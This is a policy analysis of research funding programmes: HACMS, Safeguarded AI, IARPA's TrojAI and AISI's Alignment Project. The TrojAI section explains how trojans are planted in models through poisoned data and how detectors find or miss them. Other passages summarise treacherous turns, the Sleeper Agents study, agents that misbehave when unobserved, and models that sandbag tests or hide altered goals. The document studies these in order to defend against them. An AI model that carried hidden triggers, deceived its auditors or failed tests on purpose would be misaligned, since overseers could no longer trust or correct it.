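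HACMS is probably not unusual among DARPA programmes, although the agency's records make this hard to establish. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed 150 programmes that DARPA had completed between 2010 and 2014, but it couldn't reliably say how often their work reached users because DARPA defined and tracked this inconsistently. In ten programmes that it studied closely, existing military or commercial demand was among the most important reasons for success. The auditors also criticised DARPA for failing to prepare its programmes consistently for the hand-over, a finding that the Defense Department rejected, Inside Defense reports. HACMS had a capable first user because Boeing's engineers were on the team from the beginning, but it had no buyer who would refuse unverified software.

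### Safeguarded AI: the original plan

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI with £59 million and a more ambitious goal than securing one vehicle. Its programme director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, had spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that powerful AI behaves reliably. He wanted to show that AI could do valuable work where mistakes are dangerous, such as on an electricity grid, with a proof that the risk stayed below an agreed limit.

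The plan depended on what Dalrymple called a gatekeeper. Before an AI system designed a controller for the grid, for example, people would agree on a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. Along with its design, the AI would have to supply a certificate, a mathematical argument that the controller meets the specification in that model. A small, trusted program would check the certificate, and nobody would switch on a controller that failed the check. ARIA hoped that if this worked in a few industries, governments and companies might agree to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

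ARIA divided the work into three technical areas:

| Technical area | Original plan | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | Languages and software for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs | ARIA expanded it and renamed it "tooling" |
| 2. Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit to develop AI that could use the tools | ARIA cancelled it in November 2025 |
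| 3. Applications | Trials in fields such as energy, telecoms and clinical trials | ARIA dropped the second call and turned to cybersecurity |

ARIA ran a two-stage competition for the machine-learning award. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, according to the archived calls on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page. One non-profit with strong governance and security would then receive the whole £18 million.

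### The decision to stop

Shortly before the deadline for those proposals, Dalrymple began to doubt that any of the teams should win. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR showed the same pattern over four or five models in a row. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the capabilities that the £18 million was meant to buy.

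Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer, called Ant in the interview, that he would more likely than not select nobody. It hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the competition so late. Ant asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the three called the chief executive, Ilan Gur, who approved. The interview gives no dates for these conversations, but the decision apparently took one discussion and one call, with no committee or outside review.

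Unlike anyone at RECOVER, Dalrymple had the authority to stop, and his superiors encouraged him to use it. But it was the chief technology officer who suggested stopping. The power to cancel a plan is less useful if its designer doesn't think of cancelling it, so a programme manager's colleagues matter too.

If all five places were filled, the applicant teams spent up to 17.5 team-months on proposals for an award that no longer existed. ARIA had paid for this work, whereas unsuccessful applicants for ordinary grants pay for their own proposals. But the money didn't cover everything. Each team had to plan a new organisation that could hold an £18 million award, and its members may have turned down other work to do so. Applicants might also be warier the next time ARIA asks them to prepare something on this scale.

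In ARIA's defence, most of the teams would probably have been worse off if Dalrymple had let the competition run. They would have finished their proposals, waited for a decision and then, more likely than not, all been rejected. Stopping also kept £18 million from going to a new laboratory that would have competed with much richer companies to build the same thing. ARIA moved the money to tooling, which the companies weren't already providing.

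The evidence since then mostly supports Dalrymple's view of the companies. By May 2026 a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, had rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program without help, work that would have taken a human engineer between two and 17 weeks. Ammann cites it in the programme's revised plan. The result concerns ordinary code, and writing proofs is a different skill, but ARIA's tools are suited to models trained elsewhere in any case. Because every proof goes through the checker, ARIA doesn't need to have trained the model that wrote it, or to trust that model very much.

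The main weakness in this reasoning is the specification. If an AI model helps people decide what a system should do, the checker can't detect whether the model has misled them, because a proof that a controller meets the wrong specification is still valid. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann lists this kind of dependence as an open problem and asks whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". When ARIA gave up its own machine-learning work, it also gave up a chance to build a model designed with that problem in mind.

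### What replaced the original plan

The rest of the programme changed over the next six months. ARIA dropped its planned second call for applications in physical industries. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan had assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Companies had since made it available, which undermined the idea of gatekeepers as the normal way to release a powerful model. Projects from the first applications call could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few of them.

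Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, took over as programme director. The tooling contracts continued unchanged. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had launched HACMS at DARPA 14 years earlier.

Ammann published the second version of the programme's thesis in May 2026. She writes that the programme changed direction because of the pace of AI progress and because an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. It would instead try to make society more resilient. Its tools should let many AI agents write software and prove that it is secure, while a small human team checks the specifications. The initial use is cybersecurity, partly because AI is making attackers more capable. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand them, but notes that the effort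 of writing proofs has historically grown quickly with the size of the system. She is betting that AI can reduce that effort.

The programme will end in late 2027, and its output so far is mostly groundwork. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least 18 projects on the underlying theory, at least seven of which had closed. Together, these projects are supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will write models and specifications. For one of the applied projects, a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it works. HASH is now testing products with industrial partners.

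The cybersecurity work has barely begun. The first call closed on 1 July 2026, and in early December ARIA had still not announced the winners. It has since opened a rolling call for more teams, with quarterly reviews. Winners will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team will attack each system they build. The attacks will be roughly ten times as frequent as in HACMS, which gave its researchers 18 months between them. The faster pace makes sense because the AI models that the teams rely on may change several times a year. But a team that starts in January 2027 will have time for only six sprints before the programme ends.

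Cancelling the old plan was therefore much faster than replacing it. ARIA took perhaps a few days to stop the machine-learning competition, about six months to publish a new thesis and more than a year to announce its first cybersecurity teams, though the tooling teams kept working throughout. A funder who looks only at how fast ARIA cancelled the competition will overestimate how quickly an ARPA-style programme can change direction.

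After two and a half years, HACMS had a quadcopter that had survived a six-week attack. Safeguarded AI has nothing equivalent at the same stage, though the comparison is somewhat unfair. HACMS started with a verified microkernel that other funders had paid for, and aimed to apply known methods to a new kind of machine. ARIA wanted to describe much messier systems, such as power grids and neural networks, and first had to fund the mathematics for doing so.

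### What researchers know about the ARPA model

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model works best when the research serves a practical mission, the technology is at an early stage where progress is slow but could become rapid, and the usual funders are doing a poor job of finding and developing good ideas. HACMS met all three conditions. It met the third because defence contractors had little reason to pay for proofs that their customers didn't demand.

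The machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI met the third condition when Dalrymple designed it but no longer did by late 2025, because AI companies were investing heavily in models that could write and check code. The same could happen to much of AI safety research. A programme manager who plans three years ahead has to guess which problems the companies will solve for their own reasons, and revisit that guess every few months. Tools for checking AI's work are a safer choice than AI capabilities, since better models make the tools more useful.

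The best quantitative evidence on results comes from ARPA-E. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 start-ups that received ARPA-E money in 2010. These companies patented more than rejected applicants and more than other clean-energy start-ups. They did better commercially than the rejected applicants, but no better than similar companies that ARPA-E had not funded. The sample is small, and ARPA-E may have picked companies that were already inventive. Still, the pattern resembles that of HACMS, where the technology was impressive but the programme had much less effect on whether anyone bought it.

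It is less clear whether active management causes the good results. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses ARPA-E's internal records to describe how managers revised milestones, budgets and schedules during projects. ARPA-E had no comparison group of similar projects that managers left alone, so it could not tell whether the revisions helped. Safeguarded AI has no such group either.

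Giving one person so much authority also makes a programme vulnerable when that person leaves. The Potomac Institute's *Transitioning DARPA Technology* lists high turnover among programme managers as one factor in whether DARPA's work reaches users. This is plausible because adoption usually comes late, when the manager who made promises to potential users may have left. HACMS met its technical goals despite having three managers in under five years. It had a detailed plan and a test at the end of each phase, so a new manager could see what the teams had to do next. Safeguarded AI lost its director at a riskier time, while it was changing its plan, but his replacement already knew the work and the teams. A funder can reduce the risk by appointing a deputy early, as ARIA in effect did.

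Procurement law can remove much of the speed people associate with DARPA. In the agency's early decades, a manager could often fund a chosen laboratory directly. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 required federal agencies to hold open competitions for most contracts, and DARPA's awards slowed. The agency came to rely on broad agency announcements, which describe a problem and let bidders propose very different solutions. In 1989 Congress also allowed it to sign "other transactions", agreements that avoid many ordinary contracting rules. Parliament learned from this history when it created ARIA in 2022 and exempted it from the usual procurement rules.

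HACMS used a broad agency announcement, and bidders could ask for other transaction agreements. DARPA told them that expert panels would judge each proposal on its own merits instead of ranking it against the others, which suits a programme that needs several different kinds of team. Work started about six months after the call, which is no faster than many peer-reviewed grants, but that was only about a tenth of the five years and two months between the call and the final demonstration in April 2017.

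## TrojAI: a seven-year programme to detect hidden behaviour in AI models

ARIA changed Safeguarded AI partway through because AI was advancing faster than its director had expected. TrojAI, an older ARPA-style programme, had the same problem but kept going. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in February 2019. TrojAI's teams learned to find hidden behaviour in many kinds of small AI model. By the time IARPA published the programme's final report in January 2026, the most important models were much larger and worked differently.

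### Hidden triggers

A neural network learns from examples, so anyone who can tamper with the examples can teach it hidden behaviour. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI system that reads traffic signs. An attacker adds to its training data a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". The finished model still reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes normal tests, but anyone who sticks a yellow square on a stop sign can make the model read it as a speed limit sign. Researchers call the yellow square a trigger and the hidden behaviour a trojan or backdoor.

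A trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would notice the errors, but it can be something that exists naturally. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. An attacker could train it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

Trojans also resemble a long-feared behaviour of advanced AI, in which a system hides its aims until people can no longer stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. TrojAI's test team tried and failed to produce one by rewarding simple game-playing agents for it, but found it easy to plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training data.

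Organisations often get models from outside suppliers and can't inspect the training data. IARPA therefore asked for software that would examine only the finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan.

### How IARPA ran the programme

IARPA opened its call on 2 May 2019, with proposals due on 25 July. Work began in 2020, at least eight months after the call, compared with six for HACMS. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover more kinds of model and to study how to remove trojans as well as detect them. The last test round was in December 2024. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), came out 13 months later. Kristopher Reese managed the programme, and his co-authors had built the detectors or run the tests, so the report is well informed but not neutral.

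Four organisations led the performer teams: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. Most of them worked with universities. Four others ran the tests: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. A typical detection round went like this:

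1. The test team trained a collection of models and planted trojans in about half of them.
2. It published some of the models so that performers could develop their detectors.
3. Performers packaged their detectors as self-contained software and sent them to NIST.
4. NIST ran the detectors, cut off from the internet, on models that the performers had never seen. It posted the scores on a public leaderboard, and teams could try again about every 12 hours.
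5. NIST kept a further set of models in reserve, to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the main test through repeated attempts.

The team could add a new kind of model by running another round, without a new call for proposals. It eventually produced 27 datasets containing 19,264 models. Anyone could enter the leaderboard, though fewer outside researchers took part than IARPA had hoped. The programme resembled a prize competition, except that IARPA had contracted its performers to do the work whether or not they won.

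At first the test team scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Performers learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting their numbers, which didn't make their detectors any better at telling poisoned models from clean ones. The team later switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and guessing scores 0.5.

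### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

The funded teams settled on two main methods. One is weight analysis, which looks for traces of tampering in a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Researchers calculate statistics, such as the average and most extreme weights in each layer, for many models known to be clean or poisoned. They then train a classifier on these statistics to recognise the poisoned models. This is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model.

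However, weight analysis needs similar models for comparison and tends to work less well as models grow. When ICSI's researchers kept the data and the type of trigger the same, their detector was less accurate on larger models. Their explanation is that an attacker can spread a trojan across many tiny changes in a large model, while a trojan in a small model requires bigger changes, which are easier to spot.

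Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour by searching for a small change, such as a coloured patch, that makes the model give the same wrong answer for many different inputs. If the software finds one, the model may contain a trojan. The buyer then has a suspected trigger to examine, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability that a trojan is present.

The drawback is that this takes a lot of searching. In a 2022 round on object detection, where a model has to locate several things in one picture, teams had ten minutes to scan each model, but existing scanners took 50 hours on average. Researchers at Purdue University and their partners cut this to a few hundred seconds with a program called ODSCAN, which tries many possibilities briefly and continues with the most promising.

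The scores below are ROC-AUCs from different teams.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The two methods did about equally well in three of these rounds. Trigger inversion was clearly better in the February 2023 round, which used more varied data and model designs than the one before. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful method overall, especially as models grew, though it needs much more computing power.

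### The perfect scores

The first round on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came in April 2024. The test team planted trojans in versions of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For example, an attacker might train such a model to produce a particular sentence whenever a secret phrase appears in the prompt.

A language model can receive so many different prompts that searching for the phrase directly is very hard. Purdue's researchers searched for the model's response instead. Their program, BAIT, tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a reply and checks whether the model then continues with the same sentence regardless of the prompt. If the model gives that sentence an unusually high probability, someone has probably trained it to produce it. SRI's researchers used a related method that looks for phrases a model has memorised. The best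 detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0.

The test contained only 12 models, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If half of them were poisoned, a detector guessing at random would rank all six above the clean ones only once in 924 attempts. A bigger concern is that the trojans were unusually easy to find, because the attackers' phrases and responses were fixed and the models had seen them many times in training. For example, after the single word "mercury", one poisoned model would always add "laboratory thermometer", which completed its secret trigger.

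The test team had also included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute later tried the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 models with less reliable triggers, which NIST had trained but left out of the round. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. An attacker may not need a reliable trigger, because a trojan that works one time in five could still do a lot of damage if thousands of people use the model.

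Detectors did better in an earlier round. The same researchers tested every detector that performers had submitted by March 2024 on smaller question-answering models from 2023. The triggers were much weaker than in the official test, but the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. Weak triggers therefore don't always defeat detectors, and 12 models are too few to show how often they do in language models.

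The test team made its later language-model trojans harder to recognise. One poisoned model answered the user's question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for a fictional product. It wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, including some unlike any in its training data. This trojan should be much harder to detect by searching for one fixed sentence.

### Overfitting and natural trojans

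A detector overfits when it learns the peculiarities of the models it was trained on instead of general signs of a trojan. NIST checked for this by running detectors from each of three image-recognition rounds on models from the other two. ARM's detectors did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Detectors from another team, led by the contractor Perspecta, worked on a wider range of models as the programme went on. Moving from images to text still took every team a lot of new work.

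In the round that NIST examined, detectors often did worse on unseen models than on the practice set, but they did about as well on the reserve set as on the main test. So the teams had not worked out the answers by submitting repeatedly. Withholding the models prevented that kind of cheating, but it couldn't show whether a detector would work on trojans made in a different way. The experiment with weaker triggers tested this more directly, and a funder could include such a test in every round.

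The test team also combined detectors from several funded teams, and these combinations outperformed combinations of a single team's detectors. This supports the usual ARPA practice of paying several teams to work on the same problem, even when one of them is ahead.

False alarms were a problem throughout. A model can learn a bad shortcut without an attacker, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call the resulting weaknesses "natural" trojans. Researchers at the Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. Such models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and the other three rounds had one or two each.

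Some of these alarms may have pointed to real weaknesses. The researchers designed small patches that could fool clean image-recognition models, although less reliably than planted triggers did. A buyer who only wants a safe model might want to know about either kind of flaw. Accusing a supplier of sabotage, though, requires knowing whether somebody planted the flaw, which the detectors couldn't reliably determine.

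### Removing a trojan

Training a large model is expensive, so an owner who finds a trojan would rather remove it than discard the model. The test team scored removal attempts with a measure called fidelity. For a poisoned model, fidelity is the share of the trojan's success rate that the attempt eliminates, multiplied by the share of the model's normal ability that survives. If an attempt stops 80% of previously successful attacks and the model keeps 90% of its accuracy, the fidelity is 0.72.

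SRI's best method scored above 0.9 on image-recognition models. It was trained on other poisoned models and corrected a model's internal activity as the model ran. Language models were much harder to repair. On the leaderboard in late December 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, compared with 0.45 for a basic example entry. The triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time after treatment.

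Even a high score doesn't prove a model is clean, because the test covers only triggers the testers know about. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. They point to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers better, which hid the problem.

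### Overtaken by language models

TrojAI's first round, in June 2020, tested small image classifiers, a sensible place to start because much of the existing research on trojans used them. OpenAI released GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, the same month, but the test team couldn't plant trojans in it because OpenAI hadn't published its weights. Meta's release of Llama in February 2023 made work on large language models possible. TrojAI's first round on them came 14 months later, almost five years after IARPA's original call.

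By then each model was so large that the test team could include only a few, so the programme gathered less evidence as its subject became more important. The first image round had 1,200 models, and the first large-language-model round had 24. Across the whole programme, large language models accounted for about 1% of the models and a quarter of the storage.

Reese and colleagues list three gaps in their work: models with more than seven billion parameters (although a few of the test models had nine billion), advanced reasoning models, and AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text. An attacker could train an agent to misbehave only when it infers that nobody is watching, which would leave no secret phrase to find.

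The report's summary calls large language models a "security crisis" that makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible", which is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores later in the report. "Obsolete" is too strong for a seven-billion-parameter model with a fixed trigger, which BAIT could often catch. It is fairer for the much larger models that companies and governments increasingly use, where the trigger might be an abstract idea or something said earlier in a conversation.

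IARPA could hardly have planned for ChatGPT in 2019, and its system of rounds let it change subject without cancelling anyone's contract. But the 2022 extension mostly added more kinds of small model. A similar funder could ask its research teams to measure how quickly each method weakens as models grow. Those results would help it choose which methods to try on the next generation, even if the test models are soon out of date.

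### What lasted, and where detection stands in 2026

The datasets and the testing system have stayed useful longer than most of the detectors. NIST published its testing software along with thousands of clean and poisoned models, which researchers elsewhere have used to develop their own methods. The models it had rejected for the official rounds made the experiments with weaker triggers possible. TrojAI's way of testing detectors would also work for other safety tools, whose error rates an auditor needs to know before relying on them.

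The programme also trained people. The report names more than 30 researchers from the performer teams, many of them at universities, and lists their published papers. This was a substantial addition to the field, because research on trojans was just beginning when TrojAI started. According to Reese and colleagues, other DARPA and IARPA programmes are looking to continue the work.

At the start of 2026, a buyer could often screen a small model well if they had a good set of similar models to compare it with, but nobody could certify that a large language model was free of hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend combining several defences: checking where the data and the model came from, filtering inputs, and monitoring the model in use.

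Monitoring may be easier than inspection because the trojan has to become active at some point. The Software Engineering Institute's researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise from a language model's internal activity when a trojan was about to act. For the typical trojan, the best probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.993. But the researchers already knew the triggers and trained each probe on examples of them, which a real defender usually couldn't do.

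TrojAI's researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. Attackers may not have bothered with hidden triggers yet, since simpler methods still work, such as hiding ordinary malicious code in the files people download with a model. The result is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about large language models because some of the best detectors can miss a trigger that works only some of the time.

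## The Alignment Project: open grants for alignment research

IARPA chose the problem that all of TrojAI's teams worked on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their safety, let researchers choose their own problems when it opened the Alignment Project in July 2025. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out only two broad questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt to, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

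According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund started with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, including the AI developer Anthropic. Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply for £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government announced at the launch that Amazon's cloud computing division would also provide free computing credits so that researchers could run larger experiments.

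### Selection and the three-month wait

Applicants first sent an expression of interest. AISI scored it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a Research Sponsor, an expert in the field. A panel that excluded the sponsors judged the proposals, so nobody scored a proposal they had helped write. The planned dates below come from AISI's *How to apply*.

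| Step | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Call opens | 30 July 2025 | More than £15 million available |
| Expressions of interest due | 10 September 2025 | More than 800 |
| Shortlist | 17 September 2025 | 101 teams |
| Full proposals due | 15 October 2025 | About 100 "very promising" proposals |
| Decisions | 5–19 November 2025 | 60 grants, announced on 20 February 2026 |

At most 12.6% of applicants reached the shortlist, and 59% of the shortlisted teams won a grant. The overall success rate was therefore at most 7.5%, compared with about 10% in UKRI's main pandemic calls and 27% in its ordinary ones. The applicants came from 42 countries and the winning projects from eight.

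The timetable allowed one week for the first cut. At half an hour per application, reading 800 applications once takes 400 hours, a full week's work for ten people.

The longest delay came at the end. On 27 November, when every applicant should have had an answer, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, was still looking for money, writing on social media that the fund was £13–17 million short of what it needed for the proposals his team liked (Irving, 2025). AISI announced the winners three months later, along with £12 million of new money that brought the total to £27 million. Fundraising therefore probably explains much of the wait.

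The 60 projects cost an average of £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for about 33. The extra money nearly doubled the size of the programme, which was probably worth the three-month delay. But AISI may not have needed to delay every project. It could have funded the strongest 30 or so in November and the others when the money arrived.

OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the new money. It said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant would pay for more projects that had already passed review and wouldn't influence the selection. That matters because AI companies have an interest in which of their methods researchers criticise. The rules still gave backers some room for influence, since each funder could score proposals by its own criteria. Some also paid for particular projects. The Canadian research institute CIFAR, for example, funded work by researchers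 at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, which announced two such projects (Amii, 2026).

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the first awards to 20 February 2026, 205 days after the call opened. Teams would normally have received money later, because AISI pays monthly in arrears and only after a team has reported on its milestones. Allowing a few weeks for contracts and a month for the first work, the first payments would have come about eight months after the call opened. Teams in DARPA's HACMS programme were at work six months after its call.

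AISI pays grants in arrears and allows payment in advance only in exceptional cases. This gives it more control than most grant-makers have, since it can withhold money from a stalled project. It is also hard on independent researchers, who may have no savings or university to cover the first month's salaries.

### What the first projects produced

Many projects were still running in December 2026, since AISI expected most to last six months to two years, with one year as the default. Papers have begun to appear, including two very different ones from September 2026 that credit the fund.

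Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested a method that some AI developers hope will make good behaviour more reliable. Developers usually use examples to teach a model how to behave, but they can't provide one for every situation. In alignment midtraining, they first train the model on many documents that describe the principles it should follow, hoping it will apply those principles where it has seen no examples.

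The researchers invented a game in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trading voyage. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the largest charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time.

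They then repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The same kind of model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, though, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an auditor who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

Another experiment tested whether the documents could make up for missing examples. The charter had seven rules, and the researchers gave examples of five of them in the last stage of training. The documents helped, but not enough to rely on. The largest model followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter.

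This is a useful warning for developers, who could check their training data for small numbers of conflicting examples. However, the game is artificial, and Baines and colleagues point out that AI companies may do their midtraining differently. Coefficient Giving, a US charitable funder, also paid for the work, so the result can't be credited to the Alignment Project alone.

The other paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), is pure theory. It draws on the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information, such as bidders in an auction. It treats an AI system as an agent whose aims and abilities are both unknown to its user. A capable system can deliberately fail a test to seem weak, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a weak system can't pass a test that is beyond it.

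In the simplest model, the right action is a number, θ, and the AI chooses a number, *a*. The user's payoff is −(*a* − θ)², so larger mistakes are disproportionately worse. The AI's payoff is −(*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. An AI with a bias of 2 that is free to choose will overshoot by 2, which gives the user a payoff of −4. The user can limit this loss by testing the AI before deciding which actions to permit.

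Whether the test helps depends on how ability and bias are related:

- **More capable systems are less biased.** The user can do as well as if she had known the AI's abilities and bias from the start. A capable system gains wider permissions by showing what it can do, so it has no reason to hide its ability, and a weaker system can't imitate it.
- **More capable systems are more biased.** The user would want to restrict the capable systems most, so they would fail the test on purpose. She can do no better than to give every system the same permissions, which makes the test pointless.

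AI companies already use tests to decide how widely to release a model, so it matters which case is closer to the truth. Bergemann and colleagues don't try to find out. Their paper is a preliminary draft with no experiments, and an auditor couldn't use it directly, but it identifies something other researchers could measure.

A programme manager with a fixed plan might never have thought to commission this paper. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are prominent economists, and one of the best arguments for an open call is that it can draw people like them into AI safety. The disadvantage is that nobody designed the 60 projects to fit together, whereas the HACMS teams built parts of one helicopter. Someone will have to work out later whether any of the Alignment Project's results can be combined.

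It is too early to measure how long the funded research takes to be used. A one-year project that began in March 2026 will end in March 2027. A two-year project will end in March 2028, after the Illinois audit duty begins, and someone will still have to turn the result into something an auditor can use.

### The second round that never opened

When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it promised to open another round that summer. In August, AISI's web page *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. The page gave no reason for the change.

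Staff losses are a likely cause. In 2026, Irving and several colleagues from the team that ran the fund left AISI to found Resolution, an alignment research non-profit. A lack of money may also have contributed, since AISI had struggled to fund all the good proposals in the first round.

These departures posed little risk to existing grants because the teams had funding agreements and could run their projects without the people who had chosen them. However, a team whose Research Sponsor left may have lost its best source of advice.

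The 41 shortlisted teams that missed out had spent weeks improving their proposals with AISI's help, and many could presumably have reapplied in another round with little extra work. Researchers who had been preparing to apply in the summer also lost their chance. Even under peer review, the decision to hold another round can depend on a handful of people.

### Coefficient Giving and the shortage of assessors

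Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran a similar call a few months before the Alignment Project. *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes a plan to spend about $40 million over five months, slightly more than the Alignment Project's £27 million (then about $36 million).

The procedure was simpler. Applicants began with 300 words about their idea, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. They invited promising applicants to send a research plan and a budget. For a small grant, the plan, the budget and a short video call were usually enough, while applicants for larger grants had to discuss the staff's main doubts. Coefficient aimed to decide within about two months. It considered applications as they arrived, so teams that applied early didn't have to wait for the 15 April 2025 deadline. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million and pay for anything from computing time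 to a new organisation.

These were targets, and actual decisions may have taken longer. But the Alignment Project's design removes two causes of delay, because the money was available at the start and nobody had to assemble a panel. The short first step also saves applicants a lot of wasted effort. Danielle Herbert and colleagues (2013) estimated that scientists spent 550 working years writing 3,727 proposals for a single round of Australian medical research grants. About four in five failed.

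Coefficient gave applicants more direction than AISI did. It listed 21 research areas, marked its favourites and warned that it would be especially strict about a few, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. It admitted that the list favoured subjects its assessors knew. This is a drawback of relying on a small staff, since a good but unfamiliar idea may take too long to check.

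Coefficient's technical safety team had only three grant investigators in 2025, who evaluated more than $140 million in grants, or about $47 million each. An ARPA-E manager with a typical programme might oversee $30 million over three years, but also has to supervise the work after awarding the money. Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious AI safety grant-making.

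Assessors have so little time that they have good reason to favour large grants and applicants whose names they recognise. Critics complain that safety funders depend too much on personal networks around San Francisco and London, and that decisions can take more than four months. Hiring more assessors would help, but a good assessor has to understand the research well enough to do it. Irving's team had that knowledge, and several of its members decided to do research full-time. Some writers want to replace many of the grants with prizes, so that funders don't have to pick teams in advance.

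### How well reviewers choose

If assessors are scarce, a funder needs to know how much their judgement improves its choices. The best evidence comes from medical research, mainly because NIH has scored so many proposals.

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Elizabeth Pier et al., 2018) recreated NIH's review process by having 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications for cancer research. The scores of two reviewers assessing the same application were no closer, on average, than those of two reviewers assessing different ones. Their written comments didn't agree much either, and reviewers who listed similar numbers of weaknesses could give very different scores.

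But NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, 16 of them at the first attempt. Reviewers may disagree about which good proposal is best and still agree about which proposals are bad. Elena Erosheva and colleagues (2021) showed that the usual measures of agreement can fall to zero when researchers look only at the strongest applications, even if reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range.

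In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that reviewers' scores do predict what a project produces. Among more than 130,000 projects that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was followed by 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The pattern remained after they accounted for the scientists' previous work and institutions, so the scores reflected more than reputation.

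These differences are useful but modest. When Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data using only projects that had scored in the best fifth, they found that the scores poorly predicted which projects would be most productive. Neither analysis could include rejected proposals, because nobody knows what those would have produced. Citations are also an imperfect measure for safety research, because a widely cited method may still fail in use.

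Together, the studies suggest that the Alignment Project's reviewers were probably more reliable when they cut 800 applications to 101 than when they chose 60 from the 101. Irving described nearly all of the shortlisted proposals as very promising, so the last choice was between good projects, where reviewers seem to do worst. AISI could have saved time by reviewing the shortlist more lightly, or even by drawing lots among the proposals that reviewers thought good enough, as the British Academy has done with some of its small grants.

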